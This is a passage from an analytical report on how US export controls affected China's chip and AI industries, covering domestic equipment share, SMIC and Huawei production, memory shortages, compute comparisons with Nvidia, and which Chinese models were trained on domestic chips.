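Allen's figures also leave out Huawei, which does not publish accounts for its chip-equipment subsidiaries. Huawei filed a patent on EUV lithography in 2022, and a Dutch newspaper later reported that a former ASML employee accused of stealing trade secrets had gone to work for Huawei. American controls hit Huawei earlier and harder than almost any other Chinese company. If the controls made any firm try much harder, it was probably Huawei, so Allen's figures may understate the response.

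### How much equipment China buys at home

Estimates of Chinese firms' share of China's equipment market vary widely. The 2023 figure in the table's second row is Allen's own, the next is from Bernstein Research, and the others are from Shivakumar and colleagues.

| Period | Chinese share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the controls tightened | 10–15% | China's equipment market |
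| 2023 | 9.6% | Dollar value of purchases by all customers operating in China |
| About 2023 | 15% | Sales by Chinese toolmakers in China |
| 2024 | 25% | China's equipment market |
| 2025 | 35% | China's equipment market |

These figures imply that the share hardly changed in the first year after October 2022 and then rose sharply. In a market of constant size, Chinese toolmakers would have had to raise their sales by two-thirds in one year to go from 15 to 25 per cent, and by 160 per cent to get there from 9.6 per cent. Some of the increase therefore probably comes from combining estimates that count different things. Allen includes every customer operating in China, and foreign-owned factories there have less reason to buy Chinese tools. An estimate that covered only Chinese-owned factories would be higher in every year.

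Hoarding would distort the trend as well. Suppose Chinese firms sell $5 billion of equipment at home in a year when their customers buy $35 billion from abroad, giving the domestic firms a 12.5 per cent share. If customers then spend only $25 billion abroad because their warehouses are full, the domestic share rises to 16.7 per cent without any extra Chinese sales. Customers did hoard. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, told investors that Chinese purchases would probably fall because buyers were struggling to "digest" what they already had.

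The rise from 25 to 35 per cent is more persuasive, because both figures come from the same account and are only a year apart. Shivakumar and colleagues add that Chinese firms now supply 40 per cent of the domestic market for etching and thin-film deposition tools. They also write that the 35 per cent figure beats a Made in China 2025 target of 30 per cent, but the 30 per cent target in Allen's list applies only to equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips. The recent gains are probably mostly in tools for older chips, so Chinese firms may have passed 30 per cent of the whole market while still falling short of 30 per cent for the more advanced equipment.

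### Orders, fear and the search for other suppliers

The Chinese government ordered some of the shift towards domestic products. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecommunications operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. This could be a reaction to Washington, or planners could have wanted stronger enforcement since 2015 and waited until domestic chips were good enough to mandate.

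The same ambiguity affects AI accelerators. The market research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese designers would supply half of China's AI chips in 2026, and at least nine of them have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 chips. Chinese companies are clearly buying more domestic accelerators than they used to, but the share is a poor guide to how much more, because the US and Chinese governments have both kept foreign accelerators out of the market.

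Shivakumar and colleagues report that Chinese production capacity for older chips grew four times as fast as world demand for them between 2014 and 2025. That period began four years before the ZTE case, and Allen thinks China would probably have expanded on this scale whatever the United States did. But he thinks the controls turned Chinese firms from rushing towards the most advanced chips to dominating the market for older ones.

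Other changes are much harder to explain by earlier plans. Industry sources told Allen that Chinese customers now require foreign toolmakers to keep American citizens out of their supply chains and to ship from outside the United States. Replacing a machine from California with one from Japan does nothing for Chinese self-sufficiency, so these requirements came from fear of American controls, not from Made in China 2025.

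Foreign firms have taken much of the business that American ones lost. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement 2026) summarises a European Commission study in which American chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 per cent while other countries sold more. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid 2026) cites an August 2026 survey of US-China Business Council members waiting for export licences, in which 82 per cent said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. These members want faster licences and would naturally stress lost business. The figure also combines Chinese suppliers with European and other Asian ones, although only a switch to a Chinese supplier counts as localisation.

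There is therefore better evidence that the controls made Chinese companies try harder to avoid American suppliers than that the controls made them try harder to buy from Chinese ones. Companies that avoid American suppliers can end up turning to Chinese ones if Washington persuades its allies to impose controls too, as it did with Japan and the Netherlands in 2023.

### What happened to individual companies

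Economists have tried to separate the effect of controls from China's general growth by comparing companies affected by the controls with similar companies that were not. The cleanest comparison uses an older policy, the June 2007 US restrictions on exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. A draft of the rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported goods in the 59 restricted categories with firms that had imported only goods in the 18 dropped categories.

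The rule cut affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States by 89.5 per cent relative to their earlier average. Their imports of those goods from the whole world fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. Compared with other firms, affected firms raised research spending by 49.1 per cent and patent applications by 41.3 per cent. The effect grew over several years, and private firms accounted for most of it.

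The firms' Chinese suppliers responded more narrowly. Those that had been selling controlled types of product to affected firms more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted technologies but did not significantly increase them in other technologies. The argument for self-created windows predicts roughly this response to denial.

It is uncertain how much of the increase the rule caused, because American officials did not choose the 18 categories at random and China had launched its mega projects in 2006, a year before the rule. The officials weighed how useful each product was to the Chinese military, how much of it the United States exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. If more of the mega-project money went to technologies with military uses, the affected firms would have received more of it and might have increased their research anyway. Liu and colleagues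 allow for differences between counties and between firms' earlier growth rates, but neither adjustment would fully remove the effect of subsidies aimed at particular technologies. The weak response among state-owned firms is some evidence against the subsidy explanation, since they might be expected to benefit most from a state programme.

The data also end in 2013, before China had its chip fund or its 2015 targets. A firm doing little research in 2007 had plenty of room to do more, but Chinese toolmakers in 2022 were already expanding as fast as they could hire, so a new shock might have added much less.

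In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), Crosignani, Han and colleagues study the more recent lists of Chinese organisations that American exporters may not freely supply. They matched the lists, which contained 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes, with a commercial database of who sells to whom, then compared American suppliers of listed organisations with other American firms of similar size in the same industry. The suppliers stopped selling to listed customers, as the law required, but also dropped unlisted Chinese customers, probably for fear that these would pass the goods on. Unlisted Chinese companies therefore had good reason to worry about their own supply.

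Listed Chinese companies replaced lost American suppliers partly by forming new ties with Chinese ones. They also bought more from foreign firms that the American rules did not cover, which for some years included ASML. In CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the study's authors concludes that effective controls must also block non-American sources. Crosignani and colleagues' evidence suggests that such controls would send more orders to Chinese suppliers, because the foreign alternative would be gone. The study's database records which firms do business together but contains little about product quality. Most of the period it covers also came before the October 2022 rules.

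The results look very different for the listed companies. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 of them with similar unlisted firms between 2012 and 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent. It had no significant effect on solvency, which suggests that the firms shrank but survived.

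That last finding is weaker than it looks. The sample included only firms with at least three years of accounts after Washington listed them, so one that collapsed within two years would not appear. The same requirement excludes nearly all of the 491 Chinese firms that Washington listed in 2023 and 2024. Some of the lost revenue may also have moved to new companies that listed firms set up to get round the rules, which Albertson and colleagues say they cannot observe. All three work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government.

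Albertson and colleagues also review several earlier papers that find more patents and higher "R&D intensity" among Chinese firms after listing. R&D intensity usually means research spending divided by sales, so it can rise when a company does no extra research. If a firm with sales of 100 and a research budget of 10 loses 58 per cent of its sales but leaves the budget alone, its intensity rises from 10 to 24 per cent. Maintaining the budget after such a loss does take determination, even though research spending hasn't increased.

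Patents are also an imperfect measure of effort, because companies file them where they expect to sell, and Chinese officials have at times rewarded the number filed, whatever the quality. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that after the United States restricted particular fields, American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in those fields compared with others. Chinese companies also filed fewer patents abroad. The paper suggests that losing American customers gave them less reason to innovate, which is the opposite of provoking them to try harder. They may also simply have stopped paying to protect inventions in countries where they could no longer sell them.

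These studies can all be right about the firms they cover. A company that loses American supplies may shrink, while the Chinese supplier it turns to gets new orders and files more patents. But these effects can't simply be added up to show whether China as a whole tried harder. If an affected supplier hires engineers away from an unaffected one, comparing the two will show a large increase in effort, even though the country has no more engineers than before.

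### Supercomputers, solar panels and cars

Work on China's Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer must have begun before the United States restricted sales to the Tianhe-2 project, although critics of the controls often cite China's supercomputers as an early case of provocation. China unveiled TaihuLight only sixteen months after the restrictions, too soon to have designed a new processor, manufactured more than 40,000 copies and assembled the machine in response. An earlier Sunway supercomputer, BlueLight, had been running on Chinese processors since 2011.

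Tianhe-2 is a better test because it was the machine that lost its supplier. Its engineers replaced the American accelerators with a Chinese design, the Matrix-2000, and had the upgraded system running by 2018. The refusal did lead to a substitute in that project, though the substitute came years after the upgrade was due.

Supercomputers also show how easily cause and effect can be reversed. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Chinese announcements of new machines in the late 2010s and early 2020s frequently led to American sanctions, including on the computer maker Sugon and the chip designer Phytium. Someone who later saw sanctioned companies advancing quickly might credit the sanctions, when Washington had sanctioned them because they were already advancing. China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the international ranking of supercomputers, in 2022, so its later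 efforts have been harder to follow.

Allen's closest comparison with industries that Washington left alone involves Naura, a leading Chinese maker of equipment for both solar cells and chips. Naura helped to replace foreign equipment in the solar industry without any American controls, and in the chip industry with them. A Chinese state newspaper reported in November 2024 that Tesla's Shanghai car factory bought more than 95 per cent of its parts locally. China plainly wanted to dominate these industries whether or not anyone threatened its supplies.

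However, the comparison is better evidence about the government than about buyers. Chinese solar panels and cars soon became cheap and good enough that people bought them willingly, but Chinese chips did not. The controls may have added little to Beijing's ambition and still made a large difference by making companies that needed chips more willing to buy Chinese ones.

### What happened when Washington allowed sales again

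When the United States reopened sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200, Beijing told companies to avoid American accelerators "unless absolutely necessary". Shivakumar and colleagues mention reports that Beijing was also planning to limit how many advanced chips companies could import.

Beijing may always have intended to shut out foreign accelerators. It let companies buy them freely until 2022 because there was no Chinese alternative worth protecting, but by 2025 China had developed one.

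China may also have stopped trusting American supply. After Washington's reversals over the H20, it could reasonably expect another ban. In the invented example based on Clayton and colleagues' model, a 25 per cent chance of coercion was enough to make a home-grown alternative worth paying for. On this view, the earlier controls had damaged China's trust in a way that a new licensing policy could not repair.

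Allen had argued in 2024 that no change in American policy would persuade China to give up replacing American equipment. If the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, he suggested, China would buy as many as it could, copy them and keep paying its own shipyards. He was right that reopening sales would not end the effort, but contrary to his example, Beijing turned most of the chips away. The difference may be that chips have commercial customers. No Chinese shipyard depends on selling submarines to private buyers, whereas Huawei loses a sale for every H200 that a Chinese data centre buys.

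Chinese internet companies seem to have trusted American supply more than their government did. Several bought the H200 once Washington allowed it. If fear of another cutoff had already turned them against Nvidia, Beijing would have had no need to hold the chips back. For advanced accelerators at least, official pressure still appears to cause much of what Shivakumar and colleagues attribute to the buyers' own caution.

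By November 2026, according to Emily Harding of CSIS, some policymakers in Washington felt misled by the argument that selling chips to China would hold back its domestic industry (EconoTimes, *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*). But the sales had reopened only partly and briefly, after seven years in which Washington had repeatedly cut Chinese companies off. Beijing's refusal suggests that China's effort to build its own chip industry is hard to reduce once it has begun. It is much weaker evidence of how hard China would have tried if the United States had kept selling all along.

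## Whether the effort has produced chips and AI capacity

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI accelerators in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It also estimates that together these chips will have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of the accelerators Nvidia makes that year. China's extra effort has produced many more chips, but not yet much compute by American standards. The effort has probably done even less for Chinese AI models, because some of the best ones still depend on foreign hardware.

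### Making advanced chips without EUV

SMIC makes its most advanced chips by repeated exposure on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a much longer wavelength than EUV. Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, says Chinese chips made this way now perform like 7- and 5-nanometre ones. In ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026), he also accepts that the extra time and cost make the method better suited to specialised batches than to mass-market products.

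Each exposure must align with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and a misaligned one can ruin the chip. If a chip has ten fine layers and each exposure spoils 1 per cent of the chips, 90 per cent survive with one exposure per layer (0.99^10) and 74 per cent with three (0.99^30). Using three exposures also triples the machine time needed for those layers.

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits 224 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis took apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, and found wiring that repeats every 32.5 nanometres. That is tighter than on Intel's most advanced process, but James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, reports that SMIC's transistor density is still 38 per cent lower than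 Intel's. SMIC can evidently print very fine lines but cannot pack a whole chip as tightly. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that the processor is also well behind foreign ones in efficiency.

Defects are a bigger problem for accelerators than for phone chips because accelerators are larger. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the yield, or share of chips that work, is e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the chip's area. Epoch gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre chip would have a yield of 12 per cent.

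Huawei has responded by making its accelerators smaller. Each one combines two pieces of silicon, which shrank from about 665 square millimetres each in the Ascend 910C of 2025 to about 400 in the Ascend 950 of 2026. At the defect density in Epoch's example, this raises the yield from 18 to 35 per cent, so each wafer produces about twice as much working silicon. Epoch thinks Huawei made the change because many of the older pieces came from TSMC, whereas SMIC has to make most of the new ones. Because it is smaller, the newer chip has less raw power than the older one for 16-bit calculations, although it can also use less precise formats that speed up AI work.

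SMIC seems to have enough customers willing to pay its costs. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's revenue passed $3 billion for the first time, its profit nearly tripled to $479.2 million, and it warned customers of higher prices. Much of that revenue comes from older chips, so these figures do not show that 7-nanometre production is profitable, but they fit the argument that American controls gave SMIC customers who have no other supplier.

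It is less clear whether SMIC has enough advanced capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe that capacity as a more immediate limit on Chinese accelerators than the ability to design them. But SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. A wafer has room for roughly 140 Ascend 950 dies. If 35 per cent of them work, a wafer yields enough for about 25 accelerators, at two dies each. The million or so Ascend 950s that Epoch expects in 2026 would then need fewer than 4,000 wafers a month. Either phone chips and other products take up most of SMIC's advanced capacity, or its real capacity and yields are much lower than these figures.

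The Biden administration hoped to push Chinese chipmaking back to where it was before it reached 14 nanometres. That clearly failed, but losing access to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography has left SMIC with about half TSMC's transistor density and a production method that makes every advanced chip more expensive.

### Replacing the lithography machines

SMIC's advanced production still relies on foreign scanners, the machines that print circuit patterns on chips. China has started making its own immersion DUV scanners. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology has delivered its first five, and that a chip factory is testing them for 28-nanometre production. China's 2015 roadmap called for such a machine by 2025, so it arrived roughly on schedule. The controls may have kept a difficult project on schedule,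 but there is little sign that they moved it ahead of schedule.

Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes the next step as limited commercial use. A factory must test whether a scanner can keep patterns aligned over thousands of wafers, and the repeated exposures needed for 7-nanometre chips leave much less room for error than a 28-nanometre process. China also plans to make only about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

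The EUV machine reportedly built in Shenzhen had not made any chips by August 2026. A prototype that can produce EUV light and print a pattern with it is not ready for production until it can do so quickly enough to pay for itself and keep running for months.

The light source alone is a large obstacle. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source that it said used 90 per cent Chinese parts. ASML's production machines reached 250 watts years ago. Because each wafer needs a certain dose of light, a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to expose it as a 250-watt one. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the device three to five years from mass production. The Shenzhen laboratory may have a better source than the one Langdao Silex showed, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains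 wide*, also judges China to be far behind. Epoch does not expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines to make a difference until after 2030.

Huawei also plans to do without EUV by using a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of transistors so that an older process can fit as many into a given area as a newer one. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, in 2026, is 54 per cent denser than the previous one. Accelerators are harder to fold because they are larger and run much hotter, and the first folded Ascend is not due until 2030.

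Shivakumar and colleagues predicted that Chinese engineers would find methods that do not depend on Western tools, and LogicFolding partly bears out that prediction. It does not need the Dutch EUV machine, but the best machines for joining the layers come from Austria and the Netherlands, and the controls do not cover them. Nvidia is also expected to stack its transistors in 2028, so Huawei might well have tried the technique without any controls.

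### The memory shortage

According to Epoch, high-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's output. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it in the last few months of 2024, before American controls took effect. Huawei used much of this stock for its 2025 accelerators, and Epoch expects the rest to run out in 2026. CXMT has only begun to make high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was using 5,000 wafers a month for it at the end of 2025, and will use 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

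Huawei has designed its chips around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. An AI model first processes the whole prompt, which mainly takes arithmetic. It then writes its answer piece by piece, and for each piece the chip has to fetch a large part of the model from memory. Huawei sells one version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, for processing prompts. The 950PR probably uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT can make in quantity. Huawei saves the high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT, which is better at writing answers.

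Comparing each chip with Nvidia's H100 converts the 2026 output into total compute. The H100 went on sale in 2022 and performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as 0.505 of an H100. The 910C was not designed for the same 8-bit format, so Epoch compares 16-bit speeds, which makes a 910C worth about 0.79 of an H100. The chip counts below are Epoch's median estimates.

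| Accelerator and its memory | Made in 2026 | H100s per chip | Total in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 950DT, Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| 950DT, smuggled memory | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| 910C, stockpiled and smuggled memory | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have the computing power of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output comes to 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's. The smuggling figures are speculative, but even at the favourable end of Epoch's range, Huawei reaches only 6 per cent. The calculation also assumes that every chip runs at full speed. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so its real share is probably lower.

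Without stockpiled or smuggled memory, Huawei's 2026 compute would fall to the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, or 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's. More than two-fifths of Huawei's total therefore depends on foreign memory, some of it bought legally before the ban. Chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory provide the equivalent of 121,000 H100s, or about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's total.

Epoch projects that Huawei, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, could make accelerators equivalent to about a million H100s in 2028, eight times as much as in 2026. Nvidia would make the equivalent of nearly 100 million. Its lead over Huawei would fall from nearly 200 to one in 2026 to about 100 to one in 2028. China would have largely solved its memory problem, as Nvidia's advantage in usable memory would shrink from 73 times to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte would grow from 2.7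 times to nine times.

Smuggling memory would do little to close the gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its domestic suppliers could provide in 2028, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Even under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch projects that Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of its projection for Nvidia in 2028.

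Huawei may do better than these forecasts. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company has brought its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. A better chip would get more compute out of each gigabyte of memory, but it would still need memory.

### What a Chinese accelerator can do

Comparisons of single chips vary widely because different AI tasks put different demands on them. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) compare the Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300. The Nvidia chip has about twice the memory and moves data to and from it about twice as fast. It does three to five times as much work when running a finished model (inference). For training a large model, they estimate that it does eight to ten times as much, because training takes more arithmetic and thousands of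 chips must keep exchanging results.

The gap is smaller per dollar. If the 950DT costs around $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 around $40,000, as Epoch assumes, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips move the same amount of data per dollar. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham also find that the 950DT uses about as much energy as the GB300 to generate the same amount of text. A Chinese company that mainly wants to run models for its customers therefore loses much less by buying Huawei chips than a company that wants to train a new model.

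Huawei also connects far more chips into one system, 384 now and 8,192 in a product due at the end of 2026, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Bigger systems can make up for weaker chips if the software keeps most of the data traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well its largest system does this.

Software has already caused problems. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but, according to Epoch AI, went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years. The controls may gradually weaken that preference, because developers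 who cannot get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, and each fault they find helps Huawei improve its software.

Other Chinese chip designers are much smaller than Huawei. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025, Iluvatar CoreX had delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year, and Biren has disclosed more than 10,000 in use. Alibaba and Baidu are increasing production of their own designs. Epoch puts Huawei's share of Chinese-made AI compute at about 80 per cent, which would bring the national total for 2026 to the equivalent of roughly 1.1 million H100s, under 5 per cent of Nvidia's output. These chips use different software and connections, so a developer cannot easily combine them to train one model, but they can take over smaller jobs, freeing the Ascends for training.

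### China's share of the world's compute

Production figures leave out the foreign chips that China already has. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and their share had been falling. That estimate excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts those at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in China. If the chips in the first estimate make up the other two-thirds, China's full share was around 7 or 8 per cent.

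Other methods give somewhat higher figures. Epoch estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that about 10 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data but measures it in gigawatts of power, which gives China 11 per cent. It assumes that China's share will rise to 15 per cent by 2031. Measuring by power overstates China's share of compute if its chips need more electricity for the same calculations.

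The gap in capacity between the largest sites is even wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia whose older Ascend chips have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the United States. Huawei has therefore shown that it can build and run a big cluster without Nvidia, but Epoch expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of only 141,000 H100s by the start of 2028.

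China would almost certainly have had more compute without the controls. Nvidia used to get between a fifth and a quarter of its data-centre revenue from China. If Chinese companies had bought just a tenth of its 2026 output, they would have gained computing power equivalent to 2.3 million H100s, about twice what all Chinese designers are making. The controls could have raised China's total compute by now only if they had created far more domestic production than exists.

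Beijing has added to the shortfall by keeping out H200 chips, so Washington is not responsible for all of it. The H200 performs as many operations a second as the H100, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong were equal in computing power to more than two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, estimated that three million H200s would exceed China's domestic output until 2028 or 2029.

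China has therefore become more self-sufficient while its share of the world's compute has shrunk. How long this lasts depends on future export controls and on how much Chinese factories can produce. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects how many times more compute the United States will have in 2030 than Chinese companies, counting both what they can use at home and what they can rent abroad.

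| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser: Chinese companies rent from large American cloud firms | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter: no H200 sales, little renting or smuggling | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given rate of Chinese production, stricter controls leave the United States further ahead. But if strict controls cause Chinese production to grow fast when it would otherwise have grown slowly, the comparison is between the bottom right and the top left of the table. The American lead in 2030 is five to one in both cases, so the controls would not have widened it, and China would be able to supply itself. In 2027, before new factories could make much difference, Rhodium expects the strict policy to double the American lead from six times to 12 times.

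### Which models used Chinese chips

The best Chinese models are months behind the best American ones, a much smaller gap than the difference in compute might suggest. The website *US vs China* cites the Stanford AI Index 2026 for a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the two countries' top models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points on various tests in early 2023. Such gaps tend to narrow as tests become too easy for the models, so the tests may explain part of this convergence.

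The best evidence that Chinese chips can train a large model comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. For 35 trillion tokens, that is 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 10^25 operations. Training would have taken 33 times as much compute if every parameter had been active.

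Meituan also disclosed that its accelerators had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out the Ascend 910C and 950. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that the chips were probably from the older Ascend 910B class and that the final run would have taken about 33 days. They find the claim technically plausible. But LongCat performs only about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so it is not evidence that China can train a leading model this way.

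DeepSeek's V4, released in preview in April 2026, is a weaker example of a model built with Chinese chips. Huawei said its Ascend 950 systems would support the model, and Reuters reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training. But the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of pieces of text, may have used Nvidia chips. In a leaked discussion with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had received about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that this is enough to serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of the later training.

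Even this would be a considerable change, since SemiAnalysis found in 2025 that DeepSeek was still generating most of its output on Western hardware. Tao notes that developers can now run the larger V4 model on several Ascend systems with freely available software. Chinese accelerators have become good enough for inference faster than for training.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models, appears to have relied on Nvidia chips. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reports the US government's allegation that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented others from foreign data centres. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, describes documents obtained by Bloomberg about a deal for 32 servers, which Moonshot disputes. Servers of this type normally hold eight chips,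 so the deal would have covered about 256 chips, far too few to train K3 in a reasonable time. It would still be evidence that banned chips were available in China.

Moonshot could probably have trained K3 on Huawei chips, but more slowly. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the final run would take 50,000 Ascend 950DTs about 49 days, and could take from 33 to 146 days depending on failures. The same number of GB300s could in theory finish in five days. The final run may be only a fifth of the total work, since developers try out many designs first. At that ratio, the whole project would occupy the Ascends for about eight months and the GB300s for less than one. A Chinese developer with only Ascends could produce a model like K3, but it would have much less time for experiments or would need many more chips.

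### Renting, efficiency and copying

The Korea Daily's *NVIDIA AI Chip* (2026) estimates that overseas rental and smuggling together supply nearly half of the Chinese AI industry's computing resources. Nobody can measure this precisely, because companies that smuggle chips or rent through intermediaries try to hide it. But if the figure is even roughly right, the growth of Chinese AI between 2022 and 2026 owed a great deal to export controls not working as intended.

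Nvidia chips became harder for Chinese companies to get in November 2026. Nvidia told its partners abroad that at least 51 per cent of their customers had to be non-Chinese, and the black-market price of a B300 rack rose to $2.8 million (Downing 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia after the American remote-access rule came out (The Information, *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). Moonshot's pursuit of that deal and the prices buyers paid suggest that Chinese accelerators were not a good substitute.

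Unnamed sources told the Business Times that month that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all overseas access. The forecast is plausible for a developer that does about half its computing abroad, since losing half its compute would double the time it needs for the same work. But Moonshot might have had reason to exaggerate, for example to win a larger allocation of Huawei chips.

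Efficient design has made up for some of the missing hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion at a time, and LongCat's engineers arranged its calculations to suit chips with little memory. Compute shortages probably encouraged this work. But Chinese developers publish many of their methods, and American companies can use them on far more chips. If an improvement doubles what everyone can do with a given chip, China gets better models, but the ratio between the two countries' AI capacity stays the same.

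Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, also saves compute, because the developer avoids some of the work of discovering how to produce those outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

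Distillation helps a follower much more than a leader, because somebody else has to build the stronger model first. It could therefore help Chinese models stay within a few months of American ones for years without catching up. It also means that a good Chinese model may be weak evidence of how good Chinese chips are. LongCat directly shows what domestic accelerators can do, whereas K3's performance may come more from Nvidia hardware, clever design and the outputs of American models.

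Heim predicted that a chip shortage would limit how many people Chinese companies could serve before it affected the quality of their models. The evidence is mixed. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to a government estimate that Tao cites, so any shortage has not stopped the technology from spreading. But China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices and fierce competition could explain this gap just as well as a chip shortage.

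Forecasts from November 2026 point to a growing gap between the countries' models. Tao relays a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could widen it through 2027, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months. If it does widen, Chinese models will have relied more on foreign chips and foreign models than on Huawei. Whether the chips or the models mattered more will be difficult to tell, because Washington is restricting both. Comparing companies may give the best clue. Losing rented Nvidia chips should hurt Moonshot much more than Meituan, while a successful crackdown on distillation should slow any developer that had been copying American models, whatever chips it uses.

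## Whether a temporary lead is worth a stronger rival later

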